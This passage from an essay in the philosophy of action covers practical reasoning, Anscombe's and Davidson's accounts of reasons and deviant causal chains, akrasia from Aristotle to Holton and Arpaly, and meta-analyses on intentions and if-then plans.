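Bench-Capon and Prakken turn several of these questions into formal counterarguments. In their example, a judge must punish an offender with prison, a fine or community service. Prison deters other people and protects society, but it sets back the offender's rehabilitation. A fine only deters. Community service helps rehabilitation, but it weakens deterrence because nobody fears it. If the judge cares more about rehabilitation than about deterrence and protection together, the argument for community service defeats the argument for prison. The fine remains an alternative because it deters without setting back rehabilitation. If the judge has no preference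 between the fine and community service, both remain acceptable, and Bench-Capon and Prakken say the judge must choose outside the system.

Their system also handles combinations of penalties poorly. Once the system selects community service, the argument for a fine is defeated, even though the judge might want to add one for deterrence.

In his 2016 survey, Thomason judged that research on planning in artificial intelligence had gone a long way towards formalising the search for means to a given goal. He found far less on where desires come from, or on how an agent with a free moment decides what to do next. He also had little to offer on how to frame a practical problem. An agent who wants to get to the airport somehow has to pick out the relevant actions and facts from everything she could do and everything she knows. The train example hides this difficulty because it has already picked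 out the strike, the child and the coach. The woman herself has to notice that a drivers' strike affects her plans and that a bakers' strike does not.

### Ranking every outcome

A decision theorist could reply that the problem comes from starting with a single end. The woman should instead rank complete outcomes, including when she arrives, what she spends and who looks after her child. If she knows the outcome of each available action, she should choose the action with the best outcome, and if she is uncertain, she can maximise expected utility. Either method gives a single answer unless two or more actions tie for best.

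This is a good reply as far as defeasibility is concerned. A function can return a different result when its inputs change, and each piece of news changes what the woman believes about her options. The example therefore doesn't refute the idea of a mapping from beliefs and desires to actions, but it does show that the mapping can't take just one desire and one belief as its inputs, because almost anything else the woman wants or believes might affect the result.

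With a ranking, one can turn the choice into a deduction. If her aim was to reach London *as cheaply as possible*, then the coach was necessary. In *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, Aune agrees that an agent can deduce a necessary means, but holds that people do not normally deduce a choice between alternatives. The choice looks like a deduction only if one adds a premise about which means are preferable, and he calls this artificial.

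Small explains that it is artificial because the woman may take the coach for its lower price without ever having aimed at the cheapest possible journey. She could equally have taken a faster train because it was faster, without giving up any aim. The only evidence that she ranked one option higher all along may be that she chose it, in which case the ranking summarises her choice without explaining it.

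Ranking the outcomes can also take the agent a lot of work. Thomason borrows a simple case from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth may be bad. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. The outcomes are few and easy to compare. But an ordinary restaurant menu and wine list allow more than 400,000 different meals, and no diner ranks them all. According to Thomason, people typically find something reasonably good and weigh it against a few alternatives.

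More computing power would help with the menu, but it might not help with factory scheduling, another of Thomason's examples. A scheduler has to meet delivery dates, keep unfinished work moving, use the machines fully and avoid disruption. Sales and production managers will disagree about how much each of these matters, and Thomason doubts that a single coherent utility function exists for the task. He also argues that preferences can result from deliberation. The woman may not know how much the London meeting matters to her, compared with a day at her child's bedside, until she has thought about it.

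She could settle for less than the best. *Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (2014) distinguishes inferences to a necessary means, to the best means and to a means that is good enough. Looking for a means that is good enough is much easier than looking for the best one, but several options may qualify. If she takes the first one that comes to mind, her choice will depend on the order in which she thinks of them as well as on what she wants and believes.

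Ties are a smaller problem. If two coaches leave together, arrive together and cost the same, a complete ranking ranks them equally, and she can take either. Small cites the philosopher Sarah Paul's suggestion that people facing a tie use a capacity to start acting that does not depend on any judgement about reasons. A designer could make a machine break ties by taking the first option on the list. That rule would be neither a belief nor a desire, but it would do no harm, since the agent does equally well either way.

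The problem is worse if the ranking has a gap. Suppose the woman cannot decide between going to London and staying with her child. If she ranked the two options equally, taking £5 off the fare would make London the better choice. But the discount almost certainly wouldn't settle the matter for her, which suggests that she has not ranked them equally and may not have ranked them at all. In that case, the decision theorist's method gives no answer, but she will still either take the 9.40 train or stay behind.

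## The poisoned water and the falling climber: reasons as an order and reasons as causes

Whether the woman with the sick child boards the 9.40 or stays at home, someone can ask her afterwards why she did it. She will mention only a few of the things she wanted and believed. Anscombe thought such an answer fits the action into an order of means and ends, and Davidson thought it also has to give a cause.

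### The man at the pump

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow, deadly poison and has told him. The people in the house are party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner hopes that once the chiefs are dead, good men will take power and perhaps even bring about the Kingdom of Heaven on earth.

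What the man is doing, like the flip of the switch that alerted the prowler, fits several descriptions. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people in the house. He is also wearing out his shoes and casting a shadow on some rocks. To find out which of these things he is doing intentionally, Anscombe asks "Why?" in a sense that calls for a reason for acting. If he replies that he didn't know he was casting a shadow, he has rejected the question, and he is not casting it intentionally. But he can say that he is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people who drink from it.

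Each answer describes what he is already doing, but takes in more of the circumstances. Anscombe labels the descriptions A to D, from moving his arm to poisoning the inhabitants, and calls the series the "A–D order". She treats them as four descriptions of one action, and D gives the intention with which he does A, B and C.

Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the descriptions of the man's action to Russian dolls, each inside the next. The series ends where the man no longer understands how one thing leads to another. He understands how the water will kill the chiefs and how their deaths will change the government. He may also hope for heaven on earth, but he has no idea how a new government would produce it, so his action doesn't extend that far.

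### From "Why?" to "How?"

The same series also works in reverse. The man is poisoning the chiefs by filling their tank, filling the tank by working the pump, and working the pump by moving his arm. Written out in that direction, it looks like the coat-maker's reasoning in Aristotle:

- End: to poison the people in the house.
- This water will poison them if it fills their tank.
- Working the pump will fill the tank.
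- Moving the handle up and down will work the pump.
- So he moves the handle up and down.

Anscombe wrote of the match with Aristotle, "I did not realise the identity until I had reached my results," in a passage that McGinn quotes in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*. Aristotle's account interested her because it "describes an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". She held that it would usually be absurd as a description of mental processes, and she did not think that the man recites these lines to himself.

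A man who has worked the pump for years may be thinking about his lunch and can still say at once why he is moving his arm, without trying to remember a train of thought. Whether each step actually leads to the next also doesn't depend on what he was thinking. If the pipe has a hole in it, working the pump will not fill the tank, however carefully he thought about it beforehand.

Anscombe considered it unimportant whether one starts from "Why?" or "How?", but Ford (2017), in *The Representation of Action*, disagrees. "Why?" is an observer's question, since the man already knows the answer, whereas he has to answer "How?" himself to achieve anything. Ford therefore proposes understanding action through calculation instead of explanation. Such a calculation sets out ways of doing one thing by doing another, and it does not explain what caused the man's arm to move.

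As with the London train, the man's end doesn't determine which means he uses. Millgram mentions that if the pipe leaked, the man could plug the hole, carry the water up in a bucket or pour poison into the milk bottles on the porch. The order shows how the parts of his action fit together, but it doesn't explain why he chose to pump the water rather than poison the milk.

### The farmer and the Jersey cow

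The list above separates the end from the premises because Anscombe denied that "I want" belongs among the premises. Small discusses her example of a farmer who reasons, "They have good Jersey cows in the Hereford market, so I'll go there." Anscombe thought it a mistake to add "I want a Jersey cow" as a first premise. The farmer would not act on the news about Hereford unless she wanted a cow, but she is thinking about cows and markets, not about her own state of mind.

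A desire can occasionally be a premise in reasoning about what to do. Alvarez (2010), in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, imagines someone who wants to eat chocolate all the time, suspects that the craving is a symptom of illness, and goes to the doctor. The craving is one of the facts she reasons from, but her goal is to be healthy. Alvarez concludes that a person's reason for pursuing something is normally the good he sees in it, or some fact about how to get it, rather than the fact that he wants it.

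A defender of the belief-desire model can accept this as a description of what people think about. The model explains the farmer's trip by her desire for a cow, and a desire can move her without her reasoning about it. A critic would also have to show that the desire does not explain the trip.

The American philosopher Michael Thompson argues that the phrase "I want to" marks how far along an action is and does not name a state that moves the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* sets out his argument with a cook who is chopping nuts. Asked why, the cook can answer "I'm making a salad", which places the chopping within a larger action and mentions no desire. If he has barely begun the salad, he can answer "I want to make a salad", which explains the chopping in the same way.

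This fits the cook better than it fits Janet, who craved a mango but couldn't be bothered to go to the shop, so her craving was not the early stage of any action. Clark raises a similar worry about intentions in *Essays on Anscombe's Intention*. As Anscombe allowed, a man may intend to buy shoes after dinner and then do nothing about it. In that case, there seems to be no action under way for his intention to be part of.

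### Two reasons for the same movement

In the early 1960s, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On the common view, even this sentence did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson's 1963 essay was largely responsible for ending that consensus, and its causal view is now dominant.

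His main argument applies to the pump. Suppose the man wants the chiefs dead and also wants the wages he earns by pumping. He therefore has two reasons to move the handle, and we could write out a correct series of means and ends for each. Now suppose he pumped only for the money. He had a reason to poison the chiefs, and he did poison them, but not for that reason. The two series can't show which reason he acted on, because both are correct and both end in the same arm movement.

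According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson thought only causation could explain the difference. The desire for wages caused the man to pump, and the desire for the chiefs' deaths did not.

Anscombe considered a man who knows the water he is pumping is poisoned but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She did not think a man could determine his intention just by announcing it, since murderers could then easily excuse themselves. But his own view of what he is doing is still central to her account. According to Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, she held that a motive interprets an action by showing what made sense of it from the agent's perspective. An agent therefore cannot have acted for a reason of which he was entirely unaware. Anscombe denied that psychoanalysis could uncover such a reason, even if it persuaded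 the patient to accept one.

On Davidson's view, people can be wrong about their reasons, just as they can be wrong about other causes. Many philosophers find support for this in a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, no one mentioned the position. Anscombe, who carefully distinguished reasons from mere causes, could answer that the position was a mere cause and nobody's reason. But in that case the shoppers' reasons leave out what made the difference, and the position of the stockings would be a better guide to the next shopper's choice than those reasons.

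Someone who rejects causes could try to distinguish the pumper's two reasons by asking what he would have done in other circumstances. If the water were running out onto the hillside, a man who wanted the chiefs dead would mend the pipe or turn to the milk bottles, while a man who wanted his wages would keep pumping as long as he was paid. This shows that Davidson moved too quickly in treating causation as the only possible answer. But we can then ask what would make the first man mend the pipe, and the obvious candidate is a lasting state that affects his behaviour. Without such a link, it would also be a remarkable coincidence that people so often do what they have reason to do.

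### The climber who lets go

Davidson soon found that causation was not enough. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls.

The case meets all three conditions that Speaks draws from Davidson's earlier essay. But the climber does not let go intentionally, and he may never have decided to. Philosophers call this a "deviant causal chain", because the right states cause the right movement in the wrong way.

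In another of Davidson's cases, the deviation comes after the man has acted. He shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. He fired the gun intentionally, and we can explain what went wrong by comparing the death with his plan. That comparison does not help with the climber, because the trouble arises before the climber has done anything. Davidson despaired of saying exactly what "the right way" is.

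Requiring that belief and desire first produce an *intention* would exclude the climber, who had no intention to let go, but it would not exclude a similar case in "The Problem of Action" (1978), by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man at a party intends to spill his drink as a signal for his confederates to begin a robbery. The thought of what will follow makes him so anxious that his hand shakes and the drink spills. He does not spill it intentionally, even though he had the intention to spill it.

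Some causalists require the mental state to cause the movement directly, with nothing in between. This rules out the climber and the robber, whose nervousness comes between their desires and the movements of their hands. But other events, such as nerve signals to the muscles, always come between a decision and a movement, so these causalists have to specify which ones are allowed. A climber's desire could also set off the tremor itself, without any separate feeling of panic. The desire would then loosen his grip as directly as desires ever cause anything, but he still would not be letting go on purpose.

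The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed in 1979 that a movement is an intentional action only if its details depend on the details of what the agent intends. A climber who lets go on purpose could do it one finger at a time or after counting to three, and if he changed his plan slightly, his fingers would move differently. If panic loosens his grip, his hands open the same way whatever he intended. This is a much better test, but Peacocke saw that a movement could pass it without being the person's own action. A neurophysiologist might read a person's intention from his brain and stimulate his nerves to produce exactly the movement he intended. To exclude this case, Peacocke added that the causal chain from intention to movement must not pass through somebody else's intentions, but this looks like an exception made for one example.

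**Continuing guidance.** Frankfurt thought causal theories were wrong to concentrate on what happens before a movement instead of during it. A driver coasting downhill may never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car as long as he is ready to brake or steer. The climber has no such control over his hands. Causalists can adopt this idea by requiring the agent's desire and belief to keep controlling the movement while it happens. This explains what is missing in the climber's case better than the other two proposals do. But bodies also guide many movements that people do not. As Frankfurt pointed out, a mechanism in the eye controls how the pupil widens when the light fades, but nobody widens his pupils as an action. A causalist therefore has to explain when guidance belongs to the person, without simply defining it as the kind found in intentional action. Another difficulty is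 that very quick movements, such as snapping one's fingers, are over before there is time to correct them.

Singh mentions that other causalists have recently turned to dispositions. On this approach, an agent acts only when she exercises her disposition to pursue what she wants in light of what she believes, and the climber who panics is not exercising it. This seems right about the climber, but it replaces the question of which causes are deviant with the question of when an agent is really exercising a disposition.

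### Anscombe's reply and its own difficulty

Anscombe rejected the search for a repair. In a later essay that Singh quotes, she wrote that "any recognizable causal connexions would be 'wrong'". She argued that whatever connection a causalist found, one could still ask whether the person had acted for the sake of the end. This argument is not conclusive, because people could sensibly ask whether a liquid made of hydrogen and oxygen was water until they learned that it was, and a correct causal account of action might look just as incomplete at first. The long run of unsuccessful repairs is better evidence for her view, as Singh suggests, although it is only inductive.

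On Singh's own account, the difference lies in the agent's understanding of what he is doing, which is part of the action and not a cause that precedes it. In Aristotle's terms it is a *formal cause*, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, as the arrangement of bricks makes them a house. In Singh's example, someone waves for the purpose of getting a friend's attention because, in waving, she understands herself as getting the friend's attention. The climber does not understand the opening of his hands as a way of getting rid of the weight, so the account does not need to rule out a deviant cause.

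This account has trouble with side effects, as the American philosopher Sarah Paul argued in "Deviant Formal Causation" (2011). The pumper who works only for wages knows he is poisoning the house as surely as he knows he is filling the tank. If knowing what he is doing makes it intentional, then he is poisoning the chiefs intentionally, which is not what Anscombe says about him. She can reply that poisoning them is no part of why he pumps. Clark draws the same distinction for someone who turns on a light knowing it will wake her partner, but not *because* she is waking him. The reply is correct, but it relies on the difference between the reasons a person has and the reasons he acts on, which Davidson introduced causes to explain.

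An agent may also do something intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding. Davidson described a man pressing hard on a form to make ten carbon copies. The man may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. Thompson answers that the man would ordinarily check the copies and try again if some were blank, so he does know that he is in the course of making ten. Clark objects that people often just press hard, as the form instructs, and never check. Even so, such a man knows *why* he is pressing hard, and this is closer to what Anscombe needs than knowing that he will succeed.

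### Does an intention come from outside the action?

In his June 2026 essay, Millgram returns to Anscombe's argument that an intention is not something added to an action. In his example, he is chopping vegetables for a salad and does not realise there is soap on the board. He is intentionally making a salad, but not intentionally putting soap in it. If the difference were a separate intention attached to behaviour that is not yet intentional, nothing in the behaviour would restrict which intention could be attached. His chopping could then be part of his commute or of enlisting in the army, which is absurd.

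Millgram does not find this convincing as it stands, and he explains why it does not persuade Michael Bratman, the leading defender of intentions as distinct states of mind. Bratman can say that an intention directs behaviour rather than merely labelling it. A state that can direct someone's chopping has to fit the knife, the vegetables and what he has already done. An intention to commute does not fit them, so it could not be the state guiding his hands.

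Millgram offers a different kind of answer on Anscombe's behalf. Once we see how the parts of an action fit together, we know under which descriptions it is intentional, because the intention *is* that structure. Mental states may or may not be how a person keeps to the structure. Millgram thinks that is a question for cognitive science, and that philosophers have no particular reason to care about the mechanism.

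This explains why the two sides so often talk past each other, but Bratman still has good reason to keep his view. The climber and a murderer can make the same movement with the same result. To tell them apart, we need to know whether anything was controlling the movement as a way of getting rid of the weight, and that is partly a question about mechanism. Anscombe's order specifies what this control has to achieve, but it does not establish that any control took place.

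### Jane and the photograph

Both sides have so far discussed people who do one thing to bring about another, but not every intentional action is like this. Someone may go skiing because it is healthy and fun. Alvarez counts this as acting for a reason, but not as practical reasoning, since the skier has not worked out a means to anything. Similarly, "He killed my father, so I shall kill him" gives a reason for revenge, but Small notes that Anscombe found no calculation in it.

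Rosalind Hursthouse went further in "Arational Actions" (1991). In her best-known example, Jane is overcome with hatred for Joan, tears at a photograph of her and gouges holes in the eyes. Hursthouse's other cases include ruffling someone's hair out of affection, jumping for joy and hurling away a tin opener that refuses to work. She calls such actions "arational" if they meet three conditions:

- the agent acts intentionally;
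- she does not act in order to achieve something that would show what good she saw in the action;
- she would not have acted in this way without the emotion.

It is hard to find a suitable means-end belief for Jane. She does not think that damaging the picture will hurt Joan. She might feel calmer afterwards, but she isn't doing it to calm down, unlike someone who tears up a photograph on a therapist's advice. If someone asks her why she is doing it, "I hate her" is a better answer than anything beginning with "in order to".

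Humeans usually reply, as Michael Smith did to Hursthouse in 1998, that Jane does have a suitable desire and belief. She wants to gouge out the eyes in the photograph, and she believes that she can do it by digging her nails in *here*. She would probably stop if she learned that the photograph was of somebody else, so her beliefs are guiding what she does.

The reply succeeds against the claim that Jane acts without any relevant belief or desire, since Davidson's definition never required a further end and he counted passing urges as pro-attitudes. But it defends the model with an explanation that tells us little. We already knew that Jane wanted to gouge out the eyes, because we saw her doing it on purpose, and the belief about her nails explains only how she managed it. Her hatred explains why anybody would want to do such a thing to a piece of paper. An hour earlier she may have had the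 same photograph and the same beliefs about it, but no wish to harm it.

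## Eating the sweet: acting against one's own judgement

Jane may see nothing wrong with what she does to the photograph, but people also do things that they think they should not do. A man thinks it would be better to leave the dessert alone, knows that he is free to leave it, and eats it. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that this ever happens. He says that nobody continues on one course while believing that a better one is open to him.

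The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) shows why the denial is attractive. Choosing the more expensive holiday or the less healthy pudding is not odd, because cost and health are only two considerations among many. A judgement about what is best *all things considered* already includes all of them. If someone makes that judgement and then does something else, it is natural to wonder whether he really meant it.

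### The drunk who recites Empedocles

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view plainly conflicts with what we observe. His own explanation, in chapter 3, uses the practical syllogism. If a man thinks everything sweet ought to be tasted, and that this is sweet, he tastes it at once unless something prevents him.

Suppose that he holds two general premises, one forbidding him to taste and the other that everything sweet is pleasant. He sees that a food is sweet and has an appetite for it. Despite the prohibition, the appetite draws him towards the food because, in W. D. Ross's translation, "it can move each of our bodily parts". The two premises don't contradict each other, since a thing can be both pleasant and forbidden. Aristotle says that the appetite, not the opinion about pleasure, opposes the rule. He adds that animals cannot be akratic, because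 they have no general judgements to act against.

To explain why the prohibition has no effect, Aristotle distinguishes having knowledge from using it. People who are asleep, mad or drunk have knowledge they can't use, and strong appetites put people in a similar condition. The man may say "I shouldn't be eating this", but that is little evidence that he is using his knowledge, since a drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles and beginners can string together the phrases of a science they do not yet understand.

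The akratic lacks "the last premise", or has it only as the drunk has the verses he recites. This premise concerns something perceived and determines what he does. Scholars disagree about which premise it is. If the rule forbids unhealthy food, it might be "this is unhealthy". It can't simply be "this is sweet", because Aristotle has just called that thought active. The Greek word for "premise" can also mean "proposition", so Aristotle may instead mean the conclusion, "I should not taste this". On either reading, the man still knows the general rule.

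This comes close to denying that akrasia happens, because a man who never properly recognises that he should leave *this* food alone is not acting against a judgement about it. Aristotle partly concedes this, remarking that the position Socrates wanted to establish seems to follow. In chapter 7, however, he describes two kinds of akratic. The impetuous one acts without deliberating, while the weak one deliberates, reaches a conclusion and fails to stand by it. The account in chapter 3 fits the impetuous akratic well, but it covers the weak one only if he no longer properly recognised his conclusion by the time he ate.

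That may be true of someone who notices the empty packet only afterwards. It is not very plausible for a diner described by the British philosopher J. L. Austin. A college serves an ice-cream bombe with one segment for each person at the table, and the diner helps himself to two. He does not snatch them or lose control, and Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

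*The Practical Syllogism and Akrasia* (1991) finds a better account in Aristotle. On the paper's reading, a practical syllogism explains an action by the strength of the reasons the agent sees for it, but a desire also has a motivational strength of its own. In the most extreme akrasia, the man eats intentionally, to satisfy a desire, and no practical syllogism explains his action. This fits Aristotle's remark that the appetite is what opposes the rule. It also allows for Austin's diner, who may see perfectly well that he has more reason to take only one segment.

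### Davidson and the third glass of wine

Donald Davidson was certain that people sometimes act against their own judgement. In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), he asked why this had seemed impossible to so many people. The Space of Reasons' *Davidson on Weakness of Will (Part 1)* (2008) illustrates his definition with Mr Smith, who judges that, all things considered, it would be better not to have a third glass of wine. Smith believes he is free to stop, but he intentionally has the third glass.

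Davidson traced the puzzle to three principles, each of which he wanted to keep:

- **P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes himself free to do either, he will do *a* if he does either of them intentionally.
- **P2.** If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, he wants to do *a* more than *b*.
- **P3.** There are akratic actions.

Smith drinks, but if he judges it better to stop, P2 implies that he wants to stop more than he wants to drink. P1 then implies that he stops if he does either intentionally.

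Giving up P2 would solve the problem easily, but thinking an action best would then have no closer connection with doing it than thinking it chic, a comparison Michael Bratman drew in 1979. Someone who cared about being chic would consider whether an action was chic, and everyone else could ignore the question. People who deliberate about what would be best, however, normally take themselves to be settling what to do.

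Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered". While deliberating, Smith makes conditional judgements: given how good the wine tastes, a third glass is better, and given his early start tomorrow, stopping is better. These judgements are consistent, just as it is consistent to think that a falling barometer makes rain likely and a red evening sky makes it unlikely. Neither weather sign alone entitles anyone to conclude outright that it will rain or that it won't. Martins (2019) discusses this comparison between practical and probabilistic reasoning.

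An all-things-considered judgement is still conditional: *given everything I take to be relevant*, stopping is better. It does not logically imply the unconditional judgement that stopping is better, and P2 concerns unconditional judgements. Smith can therefore judge that stopping is better in light of all his reasons, yet also judge unconditionally, in light of the taste alone, that drinking is better. He then wants to drink more than he wants to stop, and he drinks. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Davidson treated these unconditional judgements as equivalent to intentions, so in effect Smith bases his intention on only some of his reasons.

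Smith breaks what Davidson called the principle of continence, that we should do what we judge best on the basis of all available relevant reasons, but he does not contradict himself. He has a reason to drink but no reason to let it override the others. Davidson's account therefore explains why Smith drinks but not why he acts on the weaker reason, and Davidson thought Smith could not understand this either.

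The philosophers Paul Grice and Judith Baker doubted that Davidson's gap was possible. If Smith has considered everything and concluded in favour of stopping, it is hard to see what more he needs to conclude that stopping is better. Bratman thought that Davidson had also left out the plainest cases. He imagined Sam, who is depressed and drinking heavily. A friend assumes that Sam must think drinking is for the best, but Sam replies that it would be best to abstain and that he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam has nonetheless judged, unconditionally, in favour of drinking. Sam's denial isn't conclusive, but the only evidence for this judgement is that he is drinking. Davidson allowed for akrasia, but not for anyone acting against their final verdict.

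### Ann's second beer

Richard Holton thinks philosophers have confused akrasia with *weakness of will*, which he takes to be abandoning a resolution too readily. A resolution is an intention someone forms to resist temptations she expects.

*Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort 2023) takes up a case of Bratman's that helps to separate akrasia from weakness of will. Ann likes a beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but after two beers she can't concentrate on the book. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book, but after the first beer she briefly prefers a second. If she judges at that moment that a second beer would be best and drinks it, she is not akratic, because her judgement and her action agree. But if she had resolved to stop at one, she is weak-willed. Mr Smith could be akratic without being weak-willed, since he may never have made a resolution about wine to abandon.

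Holton believes that cases like Ann's are common, because temptation usually changes people's judgement instead of just overpowering it. One of his explanations, which Liberman reports in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), is that people foresee giving in and find it uncomfortable to expect to do something they think is a mistake. They can remove the discomfort by deciding that it isn't a mistake.

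"Too readily" is an essential part of Holton's definition. The woman who drops her plan to take the 9.40 when she hears about the strike is not weak-willed. An observer who sees only that someone has abandoned a plan therefore can't tell whether she was weak or sensible. Holton originally claimed that his definition captured what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will". In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, his 2012 paper with Joshua May, he called that claim rash. Their surveys suggested that the ordinary notion is looser and depends on both the broken resolution and the violated judgement, though the distinction between the two is still useful.

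Holton holds that a resolution consists of an intention to do something and a second intention not to let the first be deflected. Liberman argues that the second intention doesn't help. If it seems to Ann that she has a reason to drink the second beer, it will also seem to her that she has a reason to reconsider her intention to stop at one, and then an equally strong reason to reconsider her intention *not to reconsider*. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, which Ann can have because she wants to be someone who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire too, and that being an effective person does not require keeping every resolution. For example, a runner who follows her training plan too rigidly may injure herself.

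Holton answers that people can use willpower to keep the question from reopening. If so, Ann does not need a reason strong enough to outweigh the beer, because she never weighs one against the other. Whether people can do this is partly an empirical matter.

### Emily leaves chemistry

In the cases so far, the agent's judgement has been more sensible than the desire that opposed it. Nomy Arpaly describes a case where the opposite is true in "On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment" (2000). Emily has always thought she should do a PhD in chemistry, but once she starts, she becomes restless and unhappy. The research doesn't use her talents, she lacks some of the abilities it requires, and the students who thrive there are very unlike her. She notices all this but ignores it when she deliberates, because it is hard to give up a long-held conviction. One day she leaves on an impulse,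 calling herself lazy and irrational but feeling strangely relieved.

Emily acts against her judgement of what is best, but her feelings are responding to good reasons that her deliberation missed. Arpaly claims that Emily is more rational in leaving than she would have been in staying. She is still not perfectly rational, since a perfectly rational person would also have changed her judgement.

One objection is that being rational also involves managing one's own thinking properly, which Emily fails to do when she acts on an impulse she herself condemns. According to Stroud and Svirsky (2025), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, the philosopher Alison McIntyre, who had earlier defended some akratic actions, came to think she had neglected this side of rationality. The objection is fair, but Emily would not manage her thinking any better by staying. She would still be ignoring what she had noticed,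 and she would be stuck with chemistry.

Emily's case is compatible with the belief-desire model. Her decision to leave makes good sense given what she wants and what she has noticed, whereas her judgement that she should stay fits them badly. A model that used her stated view of what was best as its input would wrongly predict that she would stay.

### How often people do what they intend

Philosophers' examples show that people can act against what they say they should do, but not how often they do so. Psychologists have studied a related question by asking people what they intend to do, such as exercise five times a week, and later checking whether they did it. A stated intention need not match the person's judgement of what is best.

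In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) calculate that the correlation between intentions and later behaviour averages 0.42 across 465 studies. This does not show that the intentions produce the behaviour, because people who already exercise tend both to intend to exercise and to do it. When researchers allow for past behaviour, the correlation falls to 0.22.

Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran therefore looked for experiments. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined the results of 47 tests. In each test, researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group, the treatment significantly strengthened the relevant intention, and the researchers then compared the two groups' behaviour. Webb and Sheeran reported effects as *d*, the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. Conner and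 Norman compared these results with two later reviews of health behaviour, by Rhodes and Dickau (2012) and by McDermott and colleagues (2016).

| Review | Tests | Effect on intention (*d*) | Effect on behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, intentions changed | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Webb and Sheeran, intentions not significantly changed | 15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
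| McDermott and colleagues, physical activity or diet | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.66 on intentions means that the average person in the treatment group intends the behaviour more strongly than about 75% of the comparison group. An effect of 0.36 on behaviour puts the same person above only about 64% of them. Treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, which supports the view that intentions matter. But in the second row, behaviour changed by 0.20 although intentions hardly moved, so the treatments must also work in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident. If these contributed as much in the main 47 tests, the change in intentions would account for only about 0.16 of the 0.36. This is a rough guess, because the two sets of studies may differ in many ways.

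Most of this gap may not be akrasia. Some people change their minds before they can act. In a 2007 study by Conner and Godin, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions changed. Others find the goal harder than they expected. Intentions also predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, who may lack the time or money to carry them out. Prestwich (2015) also distinguishes people who forget what they intended from people who give another goal priority, and only the second group might be acting on a stronger desire.

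### If I finish breakfast, then I will book

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a simple remedy: a person with a goal also makes an *if-then plan*, or implementation intention, which links a situation to an action. For example, someone who wants to be screened might plan, "If I finish breakfast tomorrow, then I will book the appointment." The plan is meant to make her notice the situation and act without having to think again.

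*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65 on reaching the goal. The studies had over 8,000 participants (Gollwitzer and Oettingen). Newer estimates are lower. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) covered 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the overall effect as 0.36 and the effect on behaviour alone as 0.27. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and one statistical correction for this reduced the overall effect to 0.15. Another left it at 0.35, so the true size is uncertain, but 0.65 looks much too high.

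Results also vary from one kind of behaviour to another. In a study published in 2000, Sheeran and Sheina Orbell asked some of 114 women at an English medical practice to write down when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. Medical records showed that 92% of those asked attended within three months, compared with 69% of the others. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, by contrast, callers asked registered Democrats whether they would vote and helped them make a plan for voting. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to receive a call and 42.9% among those assigned to no call, although the callers never reached many of the first group.

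Diet falls in between. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) included only trials that encouraged both groups to eat more fruit and vegetables and also gave one group if-then plans. Across 12 comparisons, with 2,399 adults, the groups given plans reported eating about 0.29 of a portion more a day than the others. All the trials relied on what people said they ate.

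The screening study is the most useful one here, because the women in both groups were already highly motivated. Those who wrote down a time and a place gained no new reason to be screened. Writing it down may have strengthened their desire a little, but more likely it helped them recognise the moment to act. That recognition is close to what Aristotle thought the akratic was missing. Without a plan, some of the women knew that they should make an appointment but did not recognise, on any particular morning, that this was the time to do it. His account is therefore more convincing for people who never get round to something than for Austin's diner, who has the ice cream in front of him and knows what he is doing.

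### What a stronger desire can explain

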